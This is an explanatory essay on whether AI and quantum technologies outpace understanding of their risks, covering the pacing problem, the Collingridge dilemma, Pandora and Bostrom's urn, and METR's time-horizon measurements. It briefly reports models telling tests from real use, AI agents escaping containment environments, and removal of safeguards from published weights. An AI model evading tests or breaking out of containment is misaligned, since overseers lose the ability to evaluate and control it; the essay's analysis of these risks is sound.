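# Are AI and Quantum Technologies Being Deployed Faster Than Their Risks Are Understood?

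## What does it mean for a technology to outrun the understanding of its risks?

Companies, laboratories and governments are quickly turning research in artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum technology into working systems. Many scientists, officials and AI developers argue that they are moving too fast, building and releasing systems before anyone knows how those systems could cause harm or how to prevent it. Critics answer that the pace looks faster than it is, that people learn to make a technology safe by using it, and that delay also harms people.

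"The pace of technology" covers at least four different quantities, though both camps tend to talk about it as if it were one. AI and quantum technologies differ greatly on each. Hundreds of millions of people use powerful AI every week, while nobody has yet shown a quantum computer that can break the encryption in use today.

### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A single general-purpose system can handle many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, debugging a program, answering a chemistry question and, increasingly, operating a computer by itself. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best-known families.

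When ordinary software misbehaves, someone can in principle find the faulty line in the instructions a programmer wrote. A frontier model has no such line because it learns its behaviour from data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes how developers train one. They start with a network of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, and feed it vast amounts of text, images and other data. Whenever the network gets something wrong, such as the next word of a sentence, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, which are called the model's weights. After enough rounds, the network produces fluent text using billions or trillions of weights that no person chose.

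Developers can read the code that trains and runs a network, but they can't tell from it what the network will do when a stranger asks for help with a computer virus. That depends on the weights, and what the model has learned is spread across so many of them that researchers often cannot trace an answer back to its cause. Interpretability tools let researchers look inside a model, but Bengio and colleagues warn that these tools require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them badly. So developers study a finished model largely from the outside, by giving it tasks and watching what it does. Mature safety-critical industries often have to give a number for how reliably a system will avoid a particular failure, which AI developers cannot do.

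### Quantum computers, and what they threaten

An ordinary computer works on bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer works on qubits, such as single ions or tiny superconducting circuits, whose state can be a weighted combination of 0 and 1. Describing *n* qubits together takes 2ⁿ numbers, so describing 300 qubits takes more numbers than there are atoms in the visible universe. But reading the qubits returns just one string of *n* ordinary bits, so the machine can't usefully try every answer at once. The designer of a quantum algorithm has to make the contributions to wrong answers cancel and the contributions to right answers add up, and mathematicians know how to do this only for a limited set of problems. Running a payroll on a quantum computer, for example, would cost a lot and bring no benefit.

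Much of the internet's security depends on one problem in that limited set. Two parties who have never met need to agree on a secret over a line that others can listen to. With public-key cryptography, each party has a public key to hand out and a private key to keep. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message that only the private key opens. The owner of the private key can also use it to sign a document in a way that anyone can check.

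RSA, a long-established system of this kind, relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large primes *p* and *q* into *N = p × q* in an instant, but at the sizes in use, no known method lets an ordinary computer recover *p* and *q* from *N* in any practical time. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different calculation with the same property. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published quantum methods for reversing both calculations. For factoring, the method takes a number *a* and looks at the remainders of *a*, *a*², *a*³ and so on after division by *N*. These remainders repeat in a cycle whose length can usually be used to find the factors, and quantum interference is well suited to finding that length.

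Public-key cryptography protects a browser's connection to a bank, private messages, and the signature a phone uses to check that an update came from its maker. Someone with a quantum computer large and reliable enough to break the public-key systems now in use could read this private data or forge the signatures. Present machines can't do this because qubits are fragile, and correcting their errors takes many physical qubits for each dependable one. The defence is post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers. Organisations have to install it before a code-breaking quantum computer exists.

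Quantum sensing and quantum communication rely on the same physics as quantum computing but otherwise have little in common with it. Quantum sensors use fragile states that shift under the slightest change in gravity or magnetic field, which makes them good at measuring those changes. Atomic clocks, which navigation satellites have carried for decades, are one example. In quantum communication, two parties send each other quantum states, usually single particles of light. The best-known use is sharing a secret key in a way that reveals eavesdroppers, because they disturb the particles. Neither technology factors large numbers, so neither threatens public-key cryptography.

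"Deployed too fast" describes two different failures. An AI system is deployed too fast when its developer releases it before testing it adequately, and a quantum computer when it arrives before defenders have replaced the cryptography it can break. Nobody would need to sell that computer or offer it to the public, since a single intelligence service could do the harm with one machine. The remedy for one failure therefore does little for the other, and testing quantum computers more thoroughly before switching them on would not protect anyone's email.

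### Four speeds

Growth in capability is the rate at which the best systems gain abilities. One common measure for AI is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Using evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI agents could reliably complete, at least in some cases, programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Growth in quantum computing is measured by the number of qubits and how rarely they fail.

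Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether inside the developer's own company or for the public. It can lag behind capability, since leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. An outsider who watches only product launches will therefore misjudge how fast both capability and deployment are advancing.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, governments and daily life after its release. Bengio and colleagues report that leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users and have spread faster than the personal computer did. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share probably remains below 10%.

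The fourth speed is growth in safety understanding (the knowledge needed to predict how a system can cause harm and to prevent it), together with the capacity to govern. One can exist without the other: a laboratory may know of a danger that no rule requires it to address, and a regulator may have ample powers but not know which risks to use them on. Neither has a unit of measurement, but researchers can look for cases where understanding fails. Bengio and colleagues report that when researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer and more empathetic, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would not have noticed the problem before release.

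Cryptographers know which cryptographic systems a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break, and they have designed replacements. Their knowledge is well ahead of the threat, but adoption of those replacements across millions of organisations and devices lags behind.

Many bad arguments treat one kind of speed as evidence of another. Rapid improvement on benchmarks doesn't show that AI has transformed most workplaces, and slow adoption by firms is weak evidence of what one skilled attacker could do with a developer's most capable system.

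### The argument, step by step

Stripped of metaphor, the case for alarm runs like this:

1. The capability of the technology grows at a certain rate.
2. Safety understanding, and the capacity to govern, grow more slowly.
3. Harm becomes possible in the gap.
4. Some of that harm cannot be undone.
5. So the pace should fall, or the safety work should speed up.

For AI, the measured trends relevant to premise 1 are time horizons and test scores. For quantum computing, they are the number and quality of qubits, compared with estimates of how many are needed to break codes. The current dispute is whether gains on tests carry over to real work.

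Premise 2 is harder to establish than it looks, because "more slowly" requires a common scale, and none exists. The usable evidence is indirect and includes cases where tests failed to predict behaviour, signs that models can distinguish tests from real use (which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common), and rules that no longer fit the technology they cover. Some AI rules, for instance, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve results by using more computing power when the model answers a question, which such a threshold doesn't count. The comparison of rates may also matter less than the premise suggests, since a gap can remain dangerous after it stops growing, and even a growing gap can be harmless if people know enough for the uses they allow.

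The evidence for premise 3 consists of incidents and near misses. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This shows that the developers were acting without knowing the risk, but it does not prove that the danger was real. Bengio and colleagues find firmer evidence in cybercrime, where criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI. No one has recorded such harm from quantum computing, though an adversary can store encrypted data today and read it once a quantum computer can break the encryption, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

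Premise 4 holds for some deployments but not others, because only some can be reversed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it in an afternoon, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Publishing the weights also makes it easier for users to remove the safeguards. Similarly, adopting new encryption cannot protect medical or diplomatic records that an adversary has already copied.

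Step 5 follows from the four premises only if the benefits lost by slowing down are smaller than the harms avoided, somebody is able to slow down, and the time gained would go into closing the gap. Evidence on the cost of delay and on competition between developers bears on these unstated premises, and people who agree on everything else disagree about them. Because step 5 says "or", someone can also accept premises 1 to 4, oppose any slowdown, and ask for far more safety research. That is the natural reading for quantum technology, where few people propose to halt the physics research and the practical question is how fast to replace the cryptography.

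Premise 2 also assumes that understanding grows independently of use. If people learn about harms mainly by watching a technology in operation, a slower release also means slower learning. Scholars of technology worried about this long before today's AI systems existed.

### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap between how fast technology changes and how fast the laws and institutions meant to govern it adapt. The term is the subtitle of a 2011 collection by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, later defined it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018): "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". His contribution to the 2011 book attributes the gap both to faster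 progress in science and technology and to legislatures, agencies and courts becoming slower to react over the same decades. As a result, a technology may have outdated rules or none.

The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which governs police access to data held by companies such as Google and Verizon, is a clear example of a law that no longer fits the technology it covers. According to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), its drafters intended it to accommodate changes in technology, but parts of it are decades out of date. One part lets government agencies use a subpoena to demand messages that a provider has stored for 180 days or more, while newer messages require a warrant from a judge. McCutcheon (2024) finds no principle behind the 180-day line, which now divides almost anyone's inbox, and notes that a decade of reform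 attempts had failed.

Marchant and colleagues discuss remedies such as faster rule-making, mandatory periodic reviews and sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. They acknowledge that legislatures often renew expiring laws without much thought, which weakens sunset clauses.

Examples of the pacing problem deserve some caution, because failures are easier to collect than cases where an old, general rule covered a new device adequately. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI companies are already subject to criminal, contract and tort law (the law of compensation for harm), though it remains unclear how well these will work when responsibility is split among a model's developer, the firm that builds an application on it, and the user.

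### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a legislature that could pass a law overnight would need to know what to put in it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

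*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) describes Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee air pollution, leaded petrol or the strain on oil supplies. By the time people could see these problems, changing the car meant changing many other technologies that had developed around it.

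Adam Thierer, in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), treats the Collingridge dilemma as little more than the pacing problem restated, with more stress on its social causes. This seems to overlook that faster institutions would solve the pacing problem but not the Collingridge dilemma, because speed doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know what to forbid. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI policy, which they call the "evidence dilemma." Officials who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

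Collingridge gave up on prediction and recommended decisions whose mistakes people can find quickly and reverse easily. Genus and Stirling highlight his related advice to keep options open by preferring many small units to a few very large ones. AI development has not followed this advice. Bengio and colleagues observe that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can spread through all of them.

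Croy objects that the advice depends on the very foresight Collingridge said nobody has, because keeping a technology correctable costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires some estimate of how bad the mistakes will be. He also doubts that ignorance is ever so complete. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car, because they had the petrol car to learn from. The practical task is to find out how much foresight is possible in a given case.

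Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on, and the technology is hard to control once it is entrenched. The first half barely applies to quantum code-breaking, because Shor's result described the danger before anyone had a machine that could carry it out. The second half applies fully, except that the entrenched technology is the old cryptography, not the quantum computer. AI fits the dilemma badly for a different reason. Collingridge assumed that a technology's effects are at least visible by the time it is everywhere, but frontier models have spread to hundreds of millions of people while their developers still cannot explain particular answers. Society may therefore have to control AI late, without the knowledge Collingridge expected it to have by then. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues more generally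 that the tension between knowledge and control goes deeper than Collingridge's own statement of it.

### Three kinds of delay

"Governance lags behind" is still a vague complaint, and Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, tries to make it measurable. Embodied AI means AI in machines that sense and act in the physical world, such as warehouse vehicles and humanoid robots. Liu divides the delay into three:

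- Observational lag is the time until anyone can reliably see where the machines are at work and what they change.
- Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response by an authority.
- Distributive lag is the time until support reaches the workers and regions that lose out.

The first gap can arise in a warehouse when mobile robots take over moving goods while people go on picking, packing and checking. The workers keep their job titles, so employment statistics don't show that their work, hours and perhaps pay have changed. Robot counts don't show these changes either. Factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but that figure doesn't show which tasks the robots took over or whether any of them ran on general AI models.

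For Liu, the second delay ends only when an authority changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal review, activates a funded programme or delivers material help. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't end it. Voluntary pledges by AI companies presumably wouldn't either, and most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, according to Bengio and colleagues.

The three delays often follow one another because an authority can hardly respond to what it cannot see, but Liu acknowledges that they don't have to, since a government with excellent data may still do nothing. The paper offers a framework and an argument but does not measure the delays in any industry. Liu also concedes that robots may spread slowly because each site needs capital, safety certification and a new workflow, which would give institutions time that they have not had with chatbots. It would be hard to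 tell at present whether institutions were using that time, because Liu finds no widely adopted public system that tracks where such robots are at work. A regulator who responds promptly to the few deployments on record can still be far behind on the rest.

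## Where does the comparison with Pandora's box come from, and does it hold?

People who think a technology is moving too fast often say that someone has opened Pandora's box, or is about to. The phrase implies three things: a single act lets the danger out, the person who acts doesn't know what is inside, and nobody can undo it. These claims don't fit the original story especially well, and each may be true of one AI or quantum system and false of another.

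### The jar in Hesiod

The Greek poet Hesiod told the story in *Works and Days*, around 700 BC. Prometheus had stolen fire from heaven, and in revenge Zeus, the king of the gods, sent his brother Epimetheus a gift: Pandora, a woman the gods had made for the purpose. Prometheus had told Epimetheus never to accept anything from Zeus, in case it harmed people. Epimetheus didn't think of the warning when he accepted her, and understood the harm only afterwards. The brothers' names mean "forethought" and "afterthought". Pandora then took the lid off a great jar, and toil and sickness spread among people who had lived without them.

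The jar became a box in the early sixteenth century, when the scholar Erasmus retold the story in Latin and used the word for a small box. Modern retellings often add a ban on opening it. In a Winnipeg Free Press column that likens AI to the box, *Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all* (Frampton, 2026), Zeus tells Pandora never to open it and she can't resist. Hesiod's lines mention neither a ban nor curiosity. MacLennan (1995), in the notes to his translation, cites the classicist Timothy Gantz, who thought that one of Hesiod's verbs suggests Pandora knew in advance what would happen.

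In Hesiod's version, hope stayed under the rim of the jar because the lid stopped it from flying out, as Zeus wanted. Readers still dispute whether this is good for people. If the jar keeps hope safe for them, hope is a comfort, but then it is odd that hope helps people by staying in the jar when the evils had to get out to harm them. If the jar keeps hope away from people, they either lack hope or have escaped one more evil, since hope can delude. Gantz suggested, as MacLennan also reports, that the Greek word *elpis* may mean something closer to realistic expectation. On that reading, people are left without foresight, which is closer to the modern complaint about technology than the story of a disobedient girl is.

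### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

The worry behind the phrase entered the debate about computers without any reference to Pandora. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that because machines act so much faster than people, people may understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, when their criticism can have no effect. He concluded that human understanding has to develop in step with the machine's performance to avoid disaster. If Premise 2 of the modern case for alarm is right, and understanding grows more slowly than capability, this condition isn't being met.

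Wiener also explained why an off switch isn't enough. A patient with ataxia can have good muscles and still be unable to stand, because he can't sense his body's position. Similarly, people may have the power to stop a machine but lack the information to know when they should. His example was a bottle factory that runs automatically for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

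A second example was a learning machine that decides when to launch weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the country.

Wiener chose the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie freed by a fisherman in the *Arabian Nights*, and W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" as his parables. He had already warned in 1949, in a passage quoted by Vice, that the genie would not willingly go back in the bottle. The apprentice and the owner of the paw have a different problem from Pandora's, because they get exactly what they ask for and find that they asked badly. Developers can make that mistake with a system they never release, so withholding the system would not prevent it.

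Wiener's best evidence was a draughts program at IBM that could beat its own programmer, Arthur Samuel, after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel did not draw the same lesson from it. "A machine is not a genie," he replied in *Science* that September, in a passage that Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have belong to the programmer or follow from rules the programmer laid down. Unless it malfunctions, he argued, everything it produces comes from what people put into it.

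This doesn't refute Wiener's main argument, because the bottle factory in his example ruins its owner without having a will. Samuel's claim about the programmer's rules also fits frontier models poorly, since nobody writes the rules they follow when they answer.

Samuel did better on timing. In draft comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) judged the fears "largely unjustified", which seems fair for the two decades after 1960. He also thought Wiener perhaps took "undue credit for opening Pandora's box" by comparing the brain with the computer. But he noted that computers had far exceeded Wiener's expectations in handling information. Wiener's argument about what fast machines could do to slower humans is not false just because the machines took longer to arrive.

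### Joy's boxes and his critics

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) warned of "the new Pandora's boxes of genetics, nanotechnology, and robotics". Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, thought these technologies differed from nuclear weapons in two ways. Building a bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, while the new technologies would require only knowledge, which anyone can copy. An engineered organism or a self-copying robot could also multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also observed that governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century, while companies were developing the new technologies under commercial pressure and would make no profit from publicising the dangers.

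Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", meaning giving up some technologies and even some lines of research. His precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. Officials had realised that these weapons took enormous effort to create but that others could then easily copy them, so the country would be safer if it did not create them. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Joy himself expected verification to be even harder for technologies with large commercial markets.

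His forecasts have a mixed record. He thought molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, were quite likely within 20 years, but they haven't arrived. He also thought computers would be powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030, which no longer seems far-fetched.

John Seely Brown of Xerox and Paul Duguid of the University of California, Berkeley, thought Joy had left out society. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accepted that self-replication was a serious problem, but argued that technological prophets have tunnel vision, which makes threats look larger, remedies smaller, and the path ahead unavoidable. In their view, society and technology evolve together, and society changes the path a technology takes. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts promised a nuclear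 power plant in every home and pessimists envisioned nuclear apocalypse, but neither happened.

The nuclear example is less comforting than it looks, since bombs have stayed rare partly because the material is hard to make. Treaties helped too, but nobody can say how well they would have worked if the material had been easy to get. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, took a position between the two camps. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) rejected relinquishment but shared Joy's concern about self-replication, and called another sceptic short-sighted for doubting it.

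Columnists now use these images mostly when writing about AI. Frampton's column appeared in September 2026, the month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might end the human race within a few years. Eyad Abu Shakra, writing in Arab News that month, used the image of the genie and added that the dangers of AI, unlike a genie, may not need someone to release them.

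The Pandora comparison is less common in writing about quantum technology, although Vivek Wadhwa and Mauritz Kop have called quantum computing even more dangerous than AI. In the full title of *Quantum AI*, an undated page, the professional speaker van Rijmenam asks whether combining the two means "Opening Pandora's Box". The page lists surveillance, job losses and unequal access as concerns, but it doesn't mention encryption, where a quantum computer would do its best-understood damage.

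### Bostrom's urn

The most exact version of the idea comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, whose 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black one so far, which Bostrom puts down to luck.

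He illustrates the luck with an imagined history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and it later turned out that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. He asks what would have happened if it had required only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. To persuade colleagues to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. Closing every physics department would have made the expelled students wonder why, and some would have worked it out. A government could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Sooner or later, nihilists, extortionists or people who were merely curious would have destroyed cities.

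Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, which is roughly the world's current state, states can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime, no reliable mechanism solves global problems when vital security interests are at stake, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which today would be over 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

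He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction can cause it. The more damage a single use does, the less easy it has to be.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): a technology gives powerful actors, usually states, strong reasons to use it destructively. An example is a weapon that favours whoever attacks first.
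- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many people each gain a little from doing something whose combined effect is devastating.
- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology has a hidden danger, and people cause the devastation by accident.

In modern retellings, Pandora has no idea what is inside the box, which fits only Type-0. The closest real example may be the first atomic test, in 1945. Joy recounts that physicists initially worried it might set fire to the atmosphere, and went ahead after a revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. In the other types, people may know exactly what a technology does and use it anyway, so better safety testing would not be enough.

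A code-breaking quantum computer looks like a grey ball by this measure. Stolen secrets and forged signatures could do great harm, but it is hard to see how they would kill over a billion people or halve the world economy for a decade. AI is harder to classify because one general-purpose system could contribute to several of these vulnerabilities, for instance by helping a novice make a pathogen or by giving one army a decisive first strike. Nobody knows whether any AI system will be a black ball. Bostrom argues only that we shouldn't be confident the urn contains no black balls.

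Bostrom's most disputed claim is that civilisation would need ubiquitous, real-time, worldwide surveillance to have a general defence against inventions that let individuals cause mass destruction. In some scenarios, he writes, the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention appears. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on an online forum, disputes that conclusion. A commenter on the essay objects that people often misread Bostrom, and that he considers mass surveillance necessary only against something like a virus with which one malicious person could kill billions.

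The commenter is right about the word "necessary". But the same comment quotes Bostrom's view that surveillance and global governance would protect against a wide range of vulnerabilities, which he considers a strong reason in their favour. He says the strength of that reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and nobody knows how to estimate that. A long run of harmless inventions is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because nobody would be left to draw conclusions from a run that ended in disaster.

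An even more basic objection is that whoever controls the surveillance could abuse it. The limits on policing that let a terrorist work unseen also protect dissidents, journalists and anyone who plans to vote a government out. A state that removed those limits everywhere could become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow, and some people would count that as a devastated civilisation too. Worse, citizens would give up their privacy before anyone knew whether a black ball existed, and if none ever appeared, the state could claim that surveillance had prevented it. Permanent global surveillance would also run directly against Collingridge's advice to favour decisions that are easy to reverse.

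Bostrom acknowledges such drawbacks and also lists narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories wouldn't own the machines. Governments could require background checks in some biology labs. He regards these measures as partial protection against a limited set of threats. Someone who thinks a free society can have only partial protection will support only these measures, even if the hypothesis is true.

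### One act or many?

Pandora opens the box once, but an AI developer makes a series of decisions about a system: to train it, use it inside the company, sell access to it, let it act on a user's computer, and perhaps publish its weights. Other firms then decide what to build on it. The danger can grow at any of these points, and most of them offer a chance to pause and assess the risks. Joy recognized this despite his metaphor, and wrote that small advances, each sensible on its own, add up to great power and great danger. Quantum computers also develop through years of small gains in the number and quality of qubits.

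The urn fits this better, since it allows for any number of harmless draws before a fatal one. But people draw a ball without seeing its colour, whereas a company can test a model before selling it, and can sell it to a hundred customers before a million. It is unclear how much such tests reveal.

### Ignorance or foresight?

Since Shor's result, anyone who builds a code-breaking quantum computer should know what harm it could do. The Pandora comparison fits AI better, because developers have been warned about the general kinds of harm but cannot predict what a given model will do in a given situation.

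Epimetheus is a better match than Pandora for both technologies, because he ignored good advice. The remedy for that is to act on what people already know. An organisation that still hasn't planned its move to post-quantum cryptography is in his position. For AI, the remedy also has to include research, since no existing advice covers harms that nobody has yet foreseen.

### Can anyone take it back?

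Joy's own contrast helps with the third claim. Uranium has to come out of the ground and go through a refinery, while anyone can copy an idea. AI and quantum technology each involve something that behaves like uranium and something that behaves like an idea:

| What gets out | Who can use it | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted AI model, which runs on its developer's servers | Anyone the developer lets in | Yes, by cutting off access |
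| Published model weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | No, because people keep their copies |
| A published quantum algorithm | Anyone can study it, but nobody can yet run it against the keys in use | No |
| A code-breaking quantum computer | Whoever manages to build one, at first probably a few states and large companies | Its owner can switch it off, but other people's secrets stay read |

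The table makes hosting look safer than it is. A company that withdraws a model doesn't recover the malicious code the model has already written or the data stolen with its help. An intruder may steal the weights, which amounts to publishing them without the developer's consent. AI agents have also already broken out of environments meant to contain them. Customers who have rebuilt their business around a model will also resist losing it. Even so, withdrawal stops further use, so a firm that is unsure how its system will behave has a good reason to host it first.

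Published model weights come closest to the myth, though not everyone who has a copy of the largest models can run them, because that takes many specialised chips. Some developers publish weights so that outside researchers can examine the model and other people can build on it.

Shor's algorithm shows that knowledge can be public for decades without causing the harm it makes possible. Mathematicians can't take the algorithm back, but they haven't needed to, because the quantum computer it requires is so hard to build. Publishing it also warned defenders. If Shor had kept it secret, an intelligence service might have discovered it alone, and the rest of the world would have learned about it much later.

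### What the image leaves out

Companies, investors and governments decide to build frontier models and quantum computers, but the popular version of Pandora's story involves little decision. Pandora is curious, and the troubles escape. Abu Shakra's genie, which needs no one to release it, leaves people out altogether. That may describe some future system, but it doesn't describe a product launch, which people schedule and usually sign off on. Wiener, though pessimistic, placed the danger to society in "what man makes of" the machine, a remark quoted in the introduction to Pinker, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*.

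The comparison also omits the benefits. In Hesiod's story, the jar brings people only misery. The useful technology is fire, which they already have, and the jar is their punishment for it. With AI, the same capability is often both useful and dangerous. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix it or help a criminal exploit it. Refusing to open the box therefore means giving up some benefits, and the people who lose them may not be the people the refusal protects. A patient waiting for a drug and a shareholder waiting for a profit both want the work to go faster, but their reasons don't deserve equal weight.

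Finally, people can change what the box contains, which Pandora could not do. Developers can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data or train the model to refuse certain requests, though these measures are imperfect. With quantum computers, defenders can leave the machine alone and replace the cryptography it would break.

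## Are AI systems being released faster than they can be tested?

Developers test frontier models before releasing them, and outside groups test some of them too. But in 2026, the tests started to become too easy for the best models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran short of tasks hard enough to measure them. On one puzzle benchmark, no model had scored even 1% in March, but by September one model could solve most of it. Studies of harm take even longer than these tests. By the time a trial of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory came out, newer models had already replaced the ones it tested.

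### How METR measures a model

People who argue that AI is advancing quickly often cite METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, which is the length of task an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent needs. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

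METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on estimates. The AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form, the curve is:

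P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon at 50% would have a two-hour horizon at 80%.

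OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The method seems fairly stable for time horizons of up to a few hours. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, the new values generally fell within the old margins of error. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that task difficulty for AI barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some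 of the earlier growth may have been easier than it looked on the chart, and some of the later growth harder.

### Too few long tasks

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Tasks this long are hard to add because someone has to pay a professional for at least two working days per attempt. Each task also has to be self-contained, with a result that a program can check, while much real work of that length involves colleagues, customers or taste. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses.

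METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If the model passes nearly all the shorter tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of long ones, and a few different results can move it by many hours. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Those intervals are too wide to show how much better the newer model was, or to establish that it was better at all.

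METR's own staff hadn't expected to reach this point so soon. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought that forecast was much too conservative. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. The following month, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

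METR also can't test every model. An evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, tasks need repairs, and people have to review suspicious results. METR has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a published horizon. Still, that is short compared with the two and a half months between the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Creating harder tests takes longer. METR announced the limit in May and published results from a set with much longer tasks in late November.

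Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented those results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

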